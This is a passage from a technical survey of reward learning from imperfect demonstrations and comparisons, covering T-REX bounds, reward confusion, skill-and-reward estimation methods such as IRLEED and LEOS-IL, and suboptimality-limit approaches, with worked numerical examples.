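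Brown and colleagues' condition for beating a demonstrator helps to explain why test accuracy gives so little protection. The learned policy is certain to do better if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible value by more than

e + 2δ / (1 − γ)

Here e measures how far the learned policy's feature totals are from those of the best policy, and δ is the largest error in the learned reward in any state, including states that only the new policy will reach. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 2. The test pairs come from the same kinds of trajectories as the training pairs, so they can't be used to measure the error on other kinds of trajectories.

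Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions to see what made the confusion worse:

- **Irrelevant features.** Removing the joint angles and speeds from Reacher's input greatly improved the policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the reward needs.
- **Wrong labels.** Noisy labels badly damaged the policies even when test accuracy stayed high. In one comparison, a simulated judge mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, and adding more pairs from that judge seemed to make the policy worse. T-REX's tolerance of 15% errors on Hopper therefore doesn't apply to every task.
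- **Missing information.** In a separate feeding test, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward's input included the state of the food, but only 4.0% without it. The robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

HalfCheetah was an exception, because with enough pairs its learned reward gave the better policy a higher total. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simplicity, since its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. T-REX's good results on this robot may therefore be weak evidence of how well it works on tasks where success depends on several things at once.

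### Attempts to prevent the confusion

Tien and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by penalising the agent for moving away from the recorded behaviour, using a second network to estimate the penalty. The policy got worse, apparently because the agent exploited the second network's errors too.

They also tried collecting new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the current policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and updated the reward. The policies still performed poorly, so this test didn't show that the method works. The idea is still sensible, because the original data lacked examples such as a spoon behind someone's head.

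More informative features can help. The itch-scratching robot's measurements were enough to determine whether it had scratched, but the network didn't learn to combine them. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a feature that directly recorded a successful scratch. But a person then has to do part of the job, because designing such a feature requires knowing what counts as success.

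In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) choose more carefully which recordings to compare. They built six small grid tasks with deliberately misleading features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when the agent stops. If every recorded agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, and the network may learn to reward calm water anywhere.

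IMPEC keeps a range of plausible rewards instead of a single one. It picks the recording whose rank would most reduce the uncertainty. A judge then compares that recording with others until it has a place in a complete ranking. A few comparisons are enough to order it relative to every other recording in the ranking. In a task with lava to avoid, IMPEC's average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard training on pairs. It had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but with only five runs of each, the evidence is fairly weak.

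Each wrong answer also does more harm in a complete ranking, because if the judge places a poor recording near the top, IMPEC will derive wrong comparisons between it and many others. The method can only choose among existing recordings, so if no agent ever stopped away from the goal, no ranking can show that calm water is worthless on its own.

### Reward models trained on better and worse attempts since 2025

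Recent systems often start with a large pretrained model, which brings some knowledge of the task to the comparison. In Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, a language model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as computer code. PROF then scores each function without running it in the environment:

score = ½ (share of other recordings that rank below the expert + share of noisy copies that rank below the expert)

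PROF makes the noisy copies by adding random errors to the expert's recorded states and actions, which Sun and colleagues note is similar to D-REX. If a function ranks 90% of the other recordings and 70% of the noisy copies below the expert, its score is 0.8. The language model then compares the best and worst functions, explains the difference and rewrites the code. Using one expert trajectory, PROF matched or beat recent competing methods on many datasets from a standard set of simulated tasks.

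A reward function can easily score 1 without capturing the task. A reward for doing exactly what the expert did would score 1, and so would any reward that both favours the expert over the other recordings and penalises jerky movement, because the added errors make every noisy copy jerky. The task description has to steer the language model away from such functions. Because the reward is written as code rather than a neural network, people can read it and may notice that it rewards the wrong thing.

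*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares better and worse moments within a single attempt. The paper criticises robot value models that assume steady progress from the start of a recording to the end, an assumption similar to the one in T-REX's Atari rule. A person guiding a robot often grasps an object badly, notices and tries again. A model that assumes steady progress gives the bad grasp a higher value than the moments before it.

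Their method, ReTVL, asks annotators to mark only the moment when each correction begins. It assumes that the situation was better shortly before this moment and improves again afterwards, and trains a vision-language model on pairs from the two sides:

loss = −u · ln σ((V(better) − V(worse)) / T)

V is the model's estimate of progress, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This is T-REX's loss with two additions. The factor u gives less weight to moments far from the mark, and T sets how sharply the model separates the two values. Away from the corrections, the model still learns that later moments are closer to success.

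Qin and colleagues trained the model on 30 recordings for each of four real robot-arm tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a towel. In new recordings, it assigned higher values to the moments before a mistake than to the mistake itself 74% of the time, compared with 9% for Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that also learns from comparisons between whole trajectories.

They used the learned value to decide how closely the robot should imitate each part of the demonstrations, rather than having the robot maximise it. Parts where the value fell got less weight. The robot succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 41% for plain imitation and 63% for imitation weighted by a model that assumed steady progress. Each figure comes from 80 trials, so the overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

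Using the value this way gives the robot less opportunity to exploit errors in it. A mistaken value can make the robot imitate the wrong part of a recording, but it doesn't make the robot seek out situations that nobody recorded. However, the robot can only select and combine what people have demonstrated, whereas T-REX was designed to go beyond the demonstrations.

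## Estimating skill when nobody has labelled it

Rankings, win-loss records and marked corrections all indicate which demonstrations are better, but large collections often record only who produced each demonstration. Some methods therefore estimate each demonstrator's skill and the reward together. They use the estimated reward to identify which demonstrators make serious mistakes, and the estimated skill to identify whose choices are the best evidence about the reward.

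### Skill and reward come as a product

The usual starting point is the maximum-entropy model, with a separate precision βₖ for each demonstrator k:

πₖ(a|s) ∝ exp(βₖ Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing to play. A player with βₖ = 0 chooses at random, and a player with a very high βₖ almost always chooses the best action. In the model, an action that is worse than another by Δ is less likely to be chosen by a factor of exp(βₖΔ). As the precision βₖ rises, mistakes therefore become rarer, and serious mistakes become rare fastest.

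Suppose two players each choose between the wide corner and the middle, and the corner is worth r more. Player 1 chooses the corner 90% of the time and player 2 chooses it 60% of the time. The model then gives:

β₁r = ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20

β₂r = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

Dividing one by the other shows that player 1 is about 5.4 times as precise, whatever r is. The precisions themselves remain unknown because they depend on r. They are 2.20 and 0.41 if r = 1, but 0.22 and 0.04 if r = 10. Both combinations predict exactly the same strokes, so more recordings can't show which is correct.

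Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the same ambiguity in two-player games, where a highly rational player in a low-stakes game behaves just like an irrational one in a high-stakes game. They remove it by fixing the length of the reward weight vector. If they choose the wrong length, the estimated level of randomness is wrong by the same factor, but the relative importance of the features is unaffected.

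Even the ratio of 5.4 measures relative skill only if both players cared equally about winning the point. If player 2 was playing a friendly game and cared half as much, the true skill ratio is 2.7.

We need a known reward to estimate a person's absolute level of skill. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes this point about people who label data, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) applies it in a calibration phase, in which a person first works towards a reward the researchers have set. For example, researchers could tell a table tennis player that balls landing in a marked zone earn points. But players may be more precise when told what counts than when they have to judge for themselves in a match.

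In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) tested estimating only skill or only the reward while assuming the other. Their simulated people steered a robot through areas with different traffic rules. Assuming the wrong reward generally made the skill estimates worse, and assuming the wrong skill made the reward estimates worse. The wrong skill level always came from a different group (low, medium or high) than the true one, so the test shows the effect of a large error.

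They also found that low levels of skill are hard to tell apart. After 20 demonstrations, their method could not distinguish a precision of 0.1 from one of 0.2. Players with those precisions would pick the better of two actions whose values differ by 1 in 52.5% and 55% of cases, respectively.

### Giving each demonstrator a mistaken reward

Precision can describe random mistakes but not a consistent preference for the worse shot. If the corner is the better target, the model predicts that every player chooses it at least half the time, so no precision above zero can fit a timid player who hits 70% of balls to the middle.

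Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, address this with a method called IRLEED. Each demonstrator has a precision and also a personal error eₖ in the reward weights:

Rₖ = (w + eₖ)·f

πₖ(a|s) ∝ exp(βₖ Qₖ(s, a))

The weights w are the same for everyone, and Qₖ is the value under demonstrator k's own mistaken reward. The timid player can now have an error that makes the middle look better than it is.

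IRLEED starts from a guess at w, eₖ and βₖ, and computes the policy that the guess implies for each demonstrator. It then finds the gap gₖ between the demonstrator's recorded feature totals and the totals that this policy would produce. The gaps determine how to change the guess:

change in w ∝ Σ βₖgₖ

change in eₖ ∝ βₖgₖ

change in βₖ ∝ (w + eₖ)·gₖ

A demonstrator's precision rises if their recordings score higher on that person's estimated reward than the model predicted, and falls if they score lower. Demonstrators with higher precision have more influence on the shared reward. The process then repeats with the new values.

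Suppose the only feature is whether a ball goes to the corner, and its weight w starts at zero, so the model predicts 50% for everyone. One player hits 80% of balls there and another hits 20%, so the gaps between observed and predicted rates are 0.3 and −0.3. If the players have equal precisions, the gaps cancel and w doesn't change. If the first player's precision is 2 and the second's is 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45, and w rises.

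The recordings don't determine how to divide a reward between w and the errors, and the same is true of Chen and colleagues' split between a task reward and personal rewards. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward is one of the best-fitting solutions, but there are others, so they can't guarantee that IRLEED will find it. For example, a solution with a shared reward of zero could fit equally well by putting the whole reward into the personal errors. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large errors to prevent this.

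### How well IRLEED works

Without any estimate of skill, maximum-entropy IRL matches the demonstrators' pooled feature totals. Beliaev and Pedarsani show that if all demonstrators contribute equally, the resulting policy's reward equals the demonstrators' average reward.

The first IRLEED experiment used a small grid with five simulated demonstrators, who supplied 40 trajectories each. Across 121 combinations of precision and reward error, IRLEED's policy scored 30.3% higher on average than the one from ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The advantage was greatest when the demonstrators were precise but had large errors in their rewards. In one example, they visited a corner too often, and ordinary IRL inferred too high a reward there. IRLEED mostly removed the excess.

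The experimenters drew each demonstrator's errors independently, with an average of zero. In a group of five, such errors partly cancel, so the group's average error is typically less than half the size of an individual one. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when everyone tends to make the same mistake.

The next experiment used two standard control tasks with three demonstrators each. Beliaev and Pedarsani compared IRLEED with inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), an IRL method that treats all demonstrations alike. They also tested IRLEED's predecessor, ILEED, from *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022). ILEED learns a policy rather than a reward and allows a person's skill to vary between states, but it does not model each person's errors about the reward. The table shows each method's return as a multiple of the best demonstrator's when the methods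 could learn only from the recorded demonstrations.

| Task | Demonstrators | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Random and biased | 1.38 | 0.96 | 1.56 |
| Cartpole | Biased only | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Lunar Lander | Random and biased | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Lunar Lander | Biased only | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |

The result of 1.56 is less impressive than it looks because the best demonstrator in that row scored only 260, compared with 500 in the clean data. Lunar Lander gives better evidence that including the personal errors helps, since ILEED fell short of the best demonstrator there and IRLEED did not.

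A third experiment combined recordings of skilled people playing two Atari games with recordings from a trained agent. On the combined data, IRLEED scored 17% higher than IQ and 41% higher than ILEED. The people played at least as well as the agent, averaging 1,801 points in Space Invaders to the agent's 1,285. But their recordings were hard to learn from because they came from screenshots with different colours and timing. The experiment therefore shows that IRLEED can cope with mismatched recordings, but not that it can recognise poor play.

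The last experiment, with the Hopper robot, is closer to the original problem. The data came in equal amounts from three policies with returns of 3,457, 2,121 and 216. IRLEED learned more from this mixture than IQ did, but it performed better with only the best policy's data, so anyone who knew which demonstrations were good should have discarded the rest.

### Scoring an action by who takes it

*Imitating the Imperfect* uses a different model of skill. Its method, LEOS-IL, assumes that each recorded action comes from either an optimal policy or a suboptimal one, and that all demonstrators share the same two policies. Demonstrators differ only in αₖ, the fraction of their actions that come from the optimal policy.

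LEOS-IL trains a neural network to predict which demonstrator produced each recorded action. These identities are known, so nobody has to label anything. Let q be the probability that an action came from the optimal policy, assuming that both policies are equally common. If all demonstrators supply the same amount of data, the probability that demonstrator k produced the action is proportional to:

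αₖq + (1 − αₖ)(1 − q)

Suppose two demonstrators have shares of 0.9 and 0.1. For an action with q = 0.8, the two expressions are 0.74 and 0.26, so the first demonstrator should account for 74% of such actions. By design, the network can only make predictions of this form, so it learns q by learning to predict who takes each action.

The share of each demonstrator's actions that are optimal, αₖ, is unknown at first, so LEOS-IL starts with random values. After training the network for a while, it uses its own estimates to label every action with q above 0.5 as optimal, sets each αₖ to the proportion of that demonstrator's actions with this label, and trains again. If αₖ ends up nearly the same for every demonstrator, as sometimes happens, LEOS-IL discards the result and starts over.

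The formula gives the same predictions if we replace every αₖ with 1 − αₖ and every q with 1 − q, so the network can separate two kinds of play but can't determine which is good. Because a successful run can still get the labels backwards, LEOS-IL has an expert check five of them and reverses every label if most of the five are wrong.

One check worked about as well as five in the paper's tests on the Ant robot, but this depends on how accurate the labels are. In the hardest test, 86% of the labels were correct, so a single check of a random action would be wrong about 14% of the time, and a majority vote of five checks about 2% of the time.

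In a second stage, LEOS-IL trains a new policy with −ln(1 − q) as its reward. It keeps updating the network with the new policy's actions, which it treats as suboptimal, and it repeatedly relabels the highest-scoring recorded actions as optimal.

### When only a tenth of the actions are good

The researchers tested LEOS-IL on simulated robots. They created six demonstrators with 5,000 actions each by mixing actions from a fully trained policy with actions from an early version of it. In one test, the share of actions from the fully trained policy ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 across demonstrators, with an average of 0.5. In the other, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, with an average of 0.1.

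The table gives average returns. The last column is for a standard imitation method that received only the truly optimal actions from the second test.

| Robot | Suboptimal policy | ILEED, 10% optimal | LEOS-IL, 10% optimal | LEOS-IL, 50% optimal | Optimal actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,266 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 6,085 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,030 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 8,751 | 9,194 |
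| Swimmer | 42 | 34 | 195 | 305 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 554 | 605 | 2,962 | 3,959 | 3,533 |

When the share of good actions fell from 50% to 10%, LEOS-IL's return fell by between 3% and 36%. ILEED's returns at 10% were close to the suboptimal policy's, which suggests it mostly learned to copy the majority.

The scarcity hurt the first stage more. With an average share of 0.5, the first stage estimated each demonstrator's share almost perfectly. With an average of 0.1, it still ranked the demonstrators correctly but overestimated all their shares. For Walker2d, the true shares were 0.05 to 0.15 and the estimates were 0.18 to 0.29. The network wrongly labelled about 15% of the 27,000 suboptimal actions as optimal, which was more than the 3,000 actions that really were. As a result, only 43% of the actions it labelled optimal were in fact optimal, compared with 92% after the second stage.

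Part of that recovery depended on information that a real user wouldn't have. The second stage requires a setting for the fraction of recorded actions to label as optimal, and the researchers used the true average. On Ant, where the true fraction was 10%, a setting of 15% reduced the return from 5,932 to 3,663, and 20% reduced it to 1,757. Setting it too low had much less effect, with 5% giving a return of 5,888.

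The simulated data also fit the method's assumptions exactly. All the bad actions came from one policy, which behaved so differently from the good one that the network could separate them almost perfectly in the easier test. Weak human players vary in the mistakes they make, and many of their strokes are nearly as good as an expert's.

### When most players share a mistake

Estimating skill and reward together is circular. The method rates players as skilled when their choices fit its estimate of the reward, and it bases that estimate on the players it rates as skilled. If most of them share a mistake, the estimates can converge to the wrong values.

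Suppose the corner is a better target than the middle. One good player chooses the corner 90% of the time, and several timid players hit 70% of their balls to the middle. We fit the model with a precision of zero or more for each player and no personal errors. If the reward favours the corner, the model fits the timid players best with a precision of zero, which predicts an even split. If the reward favours the middle, the model fits the timid players perfectly but has to treat the good player as random.

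We can measure each poor fit by how much it lowers the log probability of the recorded strokes. Over 100 strokes, treating one timid player as random lowers it by 8.2, and treating the good player as random lowers it by 36.8. With four timid players, a reward for the corner gives a drop of 4 × 8.2 ≈ 33, so it fits better than a reward for the middle, which gives a drop of 36.8. With five, the drop for the corner rises to 41, and the reward for the middle fits better. The recordings are then about 76 times as likely under the wrong reward as under the right one. More strokes from the same players would only increase our confidence in the wrong reward.

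A rare good player can therefore outweigh a small majority by being more consistent. But an algorithm that improves its estimate step by step may not find the better solution. With four timid players, the whole group hits 42% of balls to the corner, so if all the precisions start equal, the first estimate of the reward favours the middle. The good player then seems to be making mistakes, and the next update lowers that player's precision and raises the others'.

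IRLEED could have the same problem because it also starts from the average demonstrator. In the grid experiment, Beliaev and Pedarsani finished fitting the shared reward before changing the precisions or personal errors. In the Atari experiment, they kept the precisions and personal errors fixed for the first 300,000 of 1,000,000 training steps.

The personal errors don't solve the problem either. With equal precisions, the timid players' choices imply that the corner is worth 0.85 less than the middle, and the good player's choices imply that it is worth 2.20 more. With a penalty on squared errors, the shared reward difference would be the average over the five players, −0.24, and the good player would appear to have an unusual liking for the corner.

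LEOS-IL has a different weakness because it recognises good actions only by differences in how often demonstrators take them. If everyone makes a mistake equally often in some situation, the mistake doesn't help identify who made it, so it scores 0.5, the same as a good stroke that everyone plays equally often. The five expert checks can reverse all the labels at once, but they can't correct the score of one shared mistake.

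*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a related result about people who compare two options. Their answers can reflect how good the options are, how much attention they paid and what they choose by default. The timid players' 70:30 split could mean that they value the middle 0.85 more than the corner, or equally that they value the corner 1 more than the middle but have a default bias of 1.85 towards the middle. Collecting more answers or using a larger neural network cannot distinguish these explanations without a further assumption.

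### What can break the circle

The usual assumption is that most of the data are good. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison its own reliability, so the model can explain any answer as an error. Its reward is therefore identifiable only if most comparisons are reliable. IRLEED makes a similar assumption less explicitly, since it needs the demonstrators' errors to cancel out or the better demonstrators to be precise enough to outweigh the rest.

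*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates a precision for each online worker who compares pairs of items, and allows it to be negative for workers who deliberately give wrong answers. Reversing the sign of every reward and every precision leaves all the predictions unchanged, so we can't tell from the comparisons alone whether the majority or the minority is lying.

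One test used about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older, and added artificial workers who answered at random, always chose the same side or gave reversed answers. As these workers rose from none to 44% of the total, still a minority, methods that estimated precision held up best, while simpler ones got substantially worse. Without the artificial workers, estimating precision raised the share of pairs in the right order only from 79.0%, with a standard model, to 79.2%. This may be because the original study had already removed workers who failed test questions.

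A few trusted labels can replace the majority assumption, as in LEOS-IL, where nine tenths of the actions were bad. They work best when the data already fall into two clear groups and the labels only need to show which is better. If players share several mistakes, someone has to check each mistake.

An outside score can do the same without an expert. In the example with five timid players, a record of who won each rally would probably show that hitting to the corner wins more points, even though few players do it. A calibration task is less useful because it tells players the goal, which removes the misjudgement that made them choose the middle. It can still show how precisely they pursue that goal.

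## Using limits on how much worse each demonstrator is

A match score can show both which of two players is better and by how much. If one player wins 55% of rallies against an opponent and another wins 50%, the second is only slightly worse, so whatever that player does differently can't reduce their chance of winning a rally by much. Some recent methods express this as a suboptimality limit, an upper bound on how far a demonstrator's value falls below the best possible. These methods need someone to supply the limits, whereas Beliaev and Pedarsani estimate skill from the recordings.

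These methods also put off choosing a single reward. They work with the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards that fit the evidence. Each limit can remove some rewards from this set.

### One decision and two players

Poiani, Curti and colleagues, in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the published version of their 2024 paper, study an optimal expert together with one or more weaker players. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. A reward is feasible if it makes the expert optimal and if, for every weaker player i and every state s:

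V(expert, s) − V(i, s) ≤ ξᵢ

The number ξᵢ is the limit for player i. It can be a crude overestimate, but it has to be known in advance.

Their simplest example contains a single decision. The expert takes action 1, which has reward x, and the weaker player takes action 2, which has reward y. After that, both play identically. The possible pairs (x, y) fill a square with sides of length 1. Since the expert is optimal, x must be at least y, which leaves a triangle with an area of 0.50. If we also know that ξ = 0.2, then x − y can be at most 0.2. This cuts a smaller triangle with sides of 0.8 from the corner:

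0.50 − 0.8² / 2 = 0.18

The remaining rewards form a narrow strip in which action 1 is at least as good as action 2, but not much better. With ξ = 0.5, the value that Poiani and colleagues illustrate, the strip's area is 0.375. With ξ = 1, the limit removes nothing, because two rewards between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1.

We could not have ruled out these rewards using the expert's demonstrations alone. We learn from the limit that action 2 is a reasonable substitute if action 1 becomes impossible or a machine performs it badly.

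### Which actions a limit affects

In a longer task, a player can make many different mistakes, and the limit applies to their total cost. To see how, let V(s) be the expert's value in state s. Every reward that makes the expert optimal has the form:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a)

Here ζ(s, a) is the cost of taking action a instead of the expert's action. It is zero for the actions the expert takes, and zero or more for all others. When we add up a weaker player's discounted rewards, the V terms cancel from one step to the next, as they do in potential shaping. Only the value of the starting state and the costs are left:

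V(i, s₀) = V(s₀) − E[ Σ γᵗ ζ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The player's shortfall is therefore the discounted cost of all the mistakes that player makes. If N(s) is the discounted number of times player i reaches state s, the limit becomes:

Σₛ N(s) Σₐ πᵢ(a|s) ζ(s, a) ≤ ξᵢ

An action drops out of this sum if the weaker player never takes it, because its probability πᵢ(a|s) is zero, or if the expert takes it, because its cost is zero. So the limit constrains only actions that the weaker player takes and the expert avoids. If the weaker player copies the expert exactly, the inequality becomes 0 ≤ ξᵢ, which excludes no reward.

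None of the terms is negative, so each must be below the limit on its own:

ζ(s, a) ≤ ξᵢ / ( N(s) πᵢ(a|s) )

With γ = 0.9, no policy's value can exceed 10, so no mistake can lower the value by more than 10. Suppose a weaker player has a limit of 2 and never returns to its starting position. If the player hits to the middle there 80% of the time, this mistake can lower the value by at most 2/0.8 = 2.5. If the player does so only 10% of the time, the formula gives 20, which is weaker than the limit of 10 we already had. The formula is less useful for rare mistakes because even a disastrous one can have little effect on the total.

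The most informative weaker demonstrator is thus nearly as good as the expert but often acts differently. Poiani and colleagues give the example of racing companies, which have recordings of professionals, test drivers and newcomers. If a test driver takes a different line through a corner from the professional and loses very little time, that line must be almost as good. A newcomer who takes the same line as the test driver and finishes far behind shows much less about that line, because the newcomer could have lost the time anywhere on the track.

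Poiani and colleagues also calculated these bounds for a small forest management problem with ten states and two actions. Their weaker demonstrators were the successive policies that a planning algorithm produced before reaching the best one. Many of the bounds on ζ fell well below 10. However, they computed each ξ from the true reward, so the test shows how much correct limits help but not how to obtain them.

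### What the extra recordings cost

The smaller set of rewards is harder to estimate. In the analysis by Poiani and colleagues, an algorithm can choose any state and action, observe what happens next, and observe what each player would do in that state. Adding weaker players never reduces the number of such observations needed in the worst case, because the algorithm still has to learn about the expert and the environment. When the limits are small, there are also problems in which the number needed is at least proportional to:

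ξ² / (ε² p³)

In this formula, ε is the error we are willing to accept, and p is the smallest nonzero probability with which a weaker player takes any action. Halving p multiplies the required number of observations by eight, because we bound how bad a mistake can be by dividing ξ by the mistake's probability, and a slight error in estimating a small probability changes that bound a great deal. Each weaker player must be observed this many times, so five players need about five times as many observations as one.

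In practice, how the data must be collected may be a bigger obstacle than how much is needed. Nobody can put a beginner in an arbitrary position thousands of times and see what happens. Poiani and colleagues leave learning from a fixed set of recordings for future work.

### Large gaps and small gaps

The table tennis methods use weaker players in nearly the opposite way. MMS chooses the weights that give the expert the largest possible lead. In the one-decision example, with rewards between 0 and 1, the largest lead comes from x = 1 and y = 0, which a limit of 0.2 excludes. MMS treats a difference between two players as a sign of a serious mistake by the weaker one, whereas the limit treats it as a sign of a minor mistake.

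The right interpretation depends on how badly the weaker player does, which we have to learn from something other than the recorded strokes. It is often easy to tell when someone is much worse, for example when a beginner loses 5:33, a robot drops the cup, or we generate random actions ourselves. To know that someone is only slightly worse, we need a measurement, such as a lap time or a long series of match results.

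The table tennis study has players of both kinds. The expert won 55% of his competitive rallies and Skilled 1 won 38%, a difference of 0.17 in the chance of winning a rally. They played only 75 and 53 rallies, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.34, and using that as the limit would be more cautious. Naive 4 won 13%, so that player's record is better evidence of what to avoid. Even a good estimate from match scores is an average over rallies, but the limit that Poiani and colleagues use has to hold from every state. A player who keeps up with the expert in ordinary exchanges may do much worse than the expert when out of position.

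Poiani and colleagues also prove a version of their result for players known to be at least ξ worse than the expert. This reverses the inequality, and the most informative players are then very bad ones who act differently from the expert. We can combine the two kinds of information by using upper limits for some players and lower limits for others.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, apply both to the same demonstrator, whose shortfall lies in a known range from L to U. If the weaker player in the one-decision example is between 0.1 and 0.2 worse, the remaining strip has an area of:

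(0.9² − 0.8²) / 2 = 0.085

This is less than half of the 0.18 that the upper limit left. The lower limit also removes every reward with x = y, including the reward that is zero everywhere. Upper limits can never remove these rewards, because all demonstrators perform equally well under a constant reward.

Lazzati and colleagues' method doesn't need an optimal expert. In this example, the weaker player's record and the range are enough to find the same strip, because if action 2 is at least 0.1 below the best, action 1 must be better. With three actions, we would know that at least one of the other two was better, but not which.

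Specifying the shortfall exactly can easily rule out every reward. Poiani and colleagues consider a weaker player who is exactly ξ worse than the expert from every state, when both players always repeat the same choice in the same state. They show that each mistake must then lose exactly ξ(1 − γ), so no reward fits if the weaker player makes the expert's choice in even one state. A range allows for players who make more mistakes in some positions than in others.

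### Dropping the optimal expert

Poiani and colleagues' method still depends on an optimal expert, whom few real collections of recordings include. In their May 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues give every demonstrator a limit and treat none of them as optimal. If dₖ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that demonstrator k spends on each combination of state and action, then r·dₖ is the average reward that demonstrator collects. A reward r is feasible if, for every demonstrator k:

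(highest r·d of any policy) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ

The feasible set contains every reward function that meets all these conditions. To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. The limits must be on the same scale.

Finding the highest value of any policy looks like a separate planning problem for each candidate reward. We can avoid it by introducing a list of state values v and requiring:

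v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)], for every state and action

(1 − γ) v₀ − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ, for every demonstrator

Here v₀ is the average of v over the starting states. The first line ensures that v is at least as high as the value of the best policy, so any reward that satisfies the second line also satisfies the original condition. Both lines are linear in r and v, so a standard linear program can search the whole set.

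A new demonstrator never adds rewards to the feasible set, and removes only those under which the demonstrator's shortfall exceeds the new limit. Suppose the earlier demonstrators together visited 100 combinations of state and action, and one feasible reward assigns 0.01 to each of these and 0 to all others. A new demonstrator who spends 20% of the time on other combinations receives 0.008 on average instead of 0.01, so a limit below 0.002 would exclude this reward.

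### When the limits recover the right rewards

Kim and colleagues prove two results about how close the remaining rewards are to the true reward. They measure the error as the most that the true optimal policy, which nobody recorded, could fall short of optimal under any remaining reward. If the error is zero, that policy is optimal under every remaining reward.

One result applies when some demonstrators are nearly optimal. We may mix the demonstrators, as with the teams of non-experts in MMG, and average their limits in the same proportions. The error is then at most

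‖d(mixture) − d(optimal)‖₁ + ε(mixture)

If a mixture's use of time differs from the optimal policy's by 0.1 in total, and its average limit is 0.05, the error is at most 0.15. The average can't be lower than the smallest limit, so this guarantee is weak unless at least one demonstrator has a small limit.

The other result doesn't require any demonstrator to be close to optimal. Suppose a player's limit is 0.30, and a candidate reward places the unseen optimal policy 0.28 above that player. If the candidate also places another policy 0.10 above the optimal one, the player is 0.38 below the best, which exceeds the limit and rules out the candidate. The error is small if the demonstrators are varied enough that each seriously wrong reward is ruled out in this way by at least one of them, and a finite number of demonstrators can be enough for this.

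This condition is hard to check because it refers to the optimal policy and to unknown rewards. It can fail even when the recordings include all the good strokes. Suppose two situations arise equally often, and in each, a good stroke earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. One player chooses well only in the first situation and the other only in the second, so both fall 0.5 short of the best. If we swap the rewards of the good and bad strokes in both situations, each player still gets one situation right and one wrong. Both are still 0.5 short, so limits of 0.5 can't exclude the swapped reward.

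We can rule out the swapped reward if we know that a third player, who chooses badly in both situations, is worse than the other two, because the swapped reward would make that player the best. Kim and colleagues allow for such comparisons by adding conditions of the form r·(dᵢ − dⱼ) ≥ m, where m is the least amount by which demonstrator i is known to beat demonstrator j.

### Outvoting a good demonstrator

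In the earlier example with five timid players and one good one, a model that estimated everyone's skill inferred a reward that favored the majority's behavior. Limits prevent this because the reward must satisfy each one separately. Suppose a good player takes the better of two actions 95% of the time and has a limit of 0.05, while any number of bad players always take the worse action and have limits of 1. If the worse action's reward were higher by g, the good player's shortfall would be 0.95g, so g can be at most 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053. Adding more bad players doesn't change this bound, because their limits of 1 don't exclude any rewards.

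Kim and colleagues use this case to show that a maximum-entropy estimator can remain wrong by a constant amount even when the bound in their first result is as close to zero as we like. The estimator adds up the evidence from all the demonstrators, so enough bad players can outweigh the good one. Giving the good player a much higher precision only increases the number of bad players needed. By their formula, if the good player's precision is 10 and each bad player's is 0.1, 204 bad players are enough to make the estimator prefer the worse action by at least 0.5.

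They construct a similar case for ranking methods such as T-REX. There are three actions, and the first is the best. A good player always takes the first action, a bad player always takes the third, and two middling players nearly always take the second. The ranking correctly places the good player and both middling players above the bad one. But if the rewards must add up to 1, the best fit gives all the reward to the second action, because two comparisons favour it and only one favours the first.

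This example gives the ranking method less information than the limits contain. The good player's limit is zero, which means that player is optimal, but the ranking doesn't place the good player above the middling ones. If we add the two missing comparisons and let the middling players take the first action 5% of the time, the best fit gives the entire reward to the first action. The result therefore proves that correct rankings aren't always enough, but it doesn't prove that limits do better than a complete ranking.

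### Choosing one reward from the set

Even tight limits leave many rewards, including the constant one. Kim and colleagues choose among them with the largest-gap rule described earlier, applied to the average demonstrator and a policy known to be poor:

maximise r·(d(average demonstrator) − d(baseline)), for r in the feasible set

With limits in place, the rule combines the two kinds of reasoning. It selects a reward that makes the gap over a bad policy large, while the limits keep the demonstrators close to the best possible policy. A constant reward gives a gap of zero, so the rule does not select it if another reward that meets the limits gives a larger gap.

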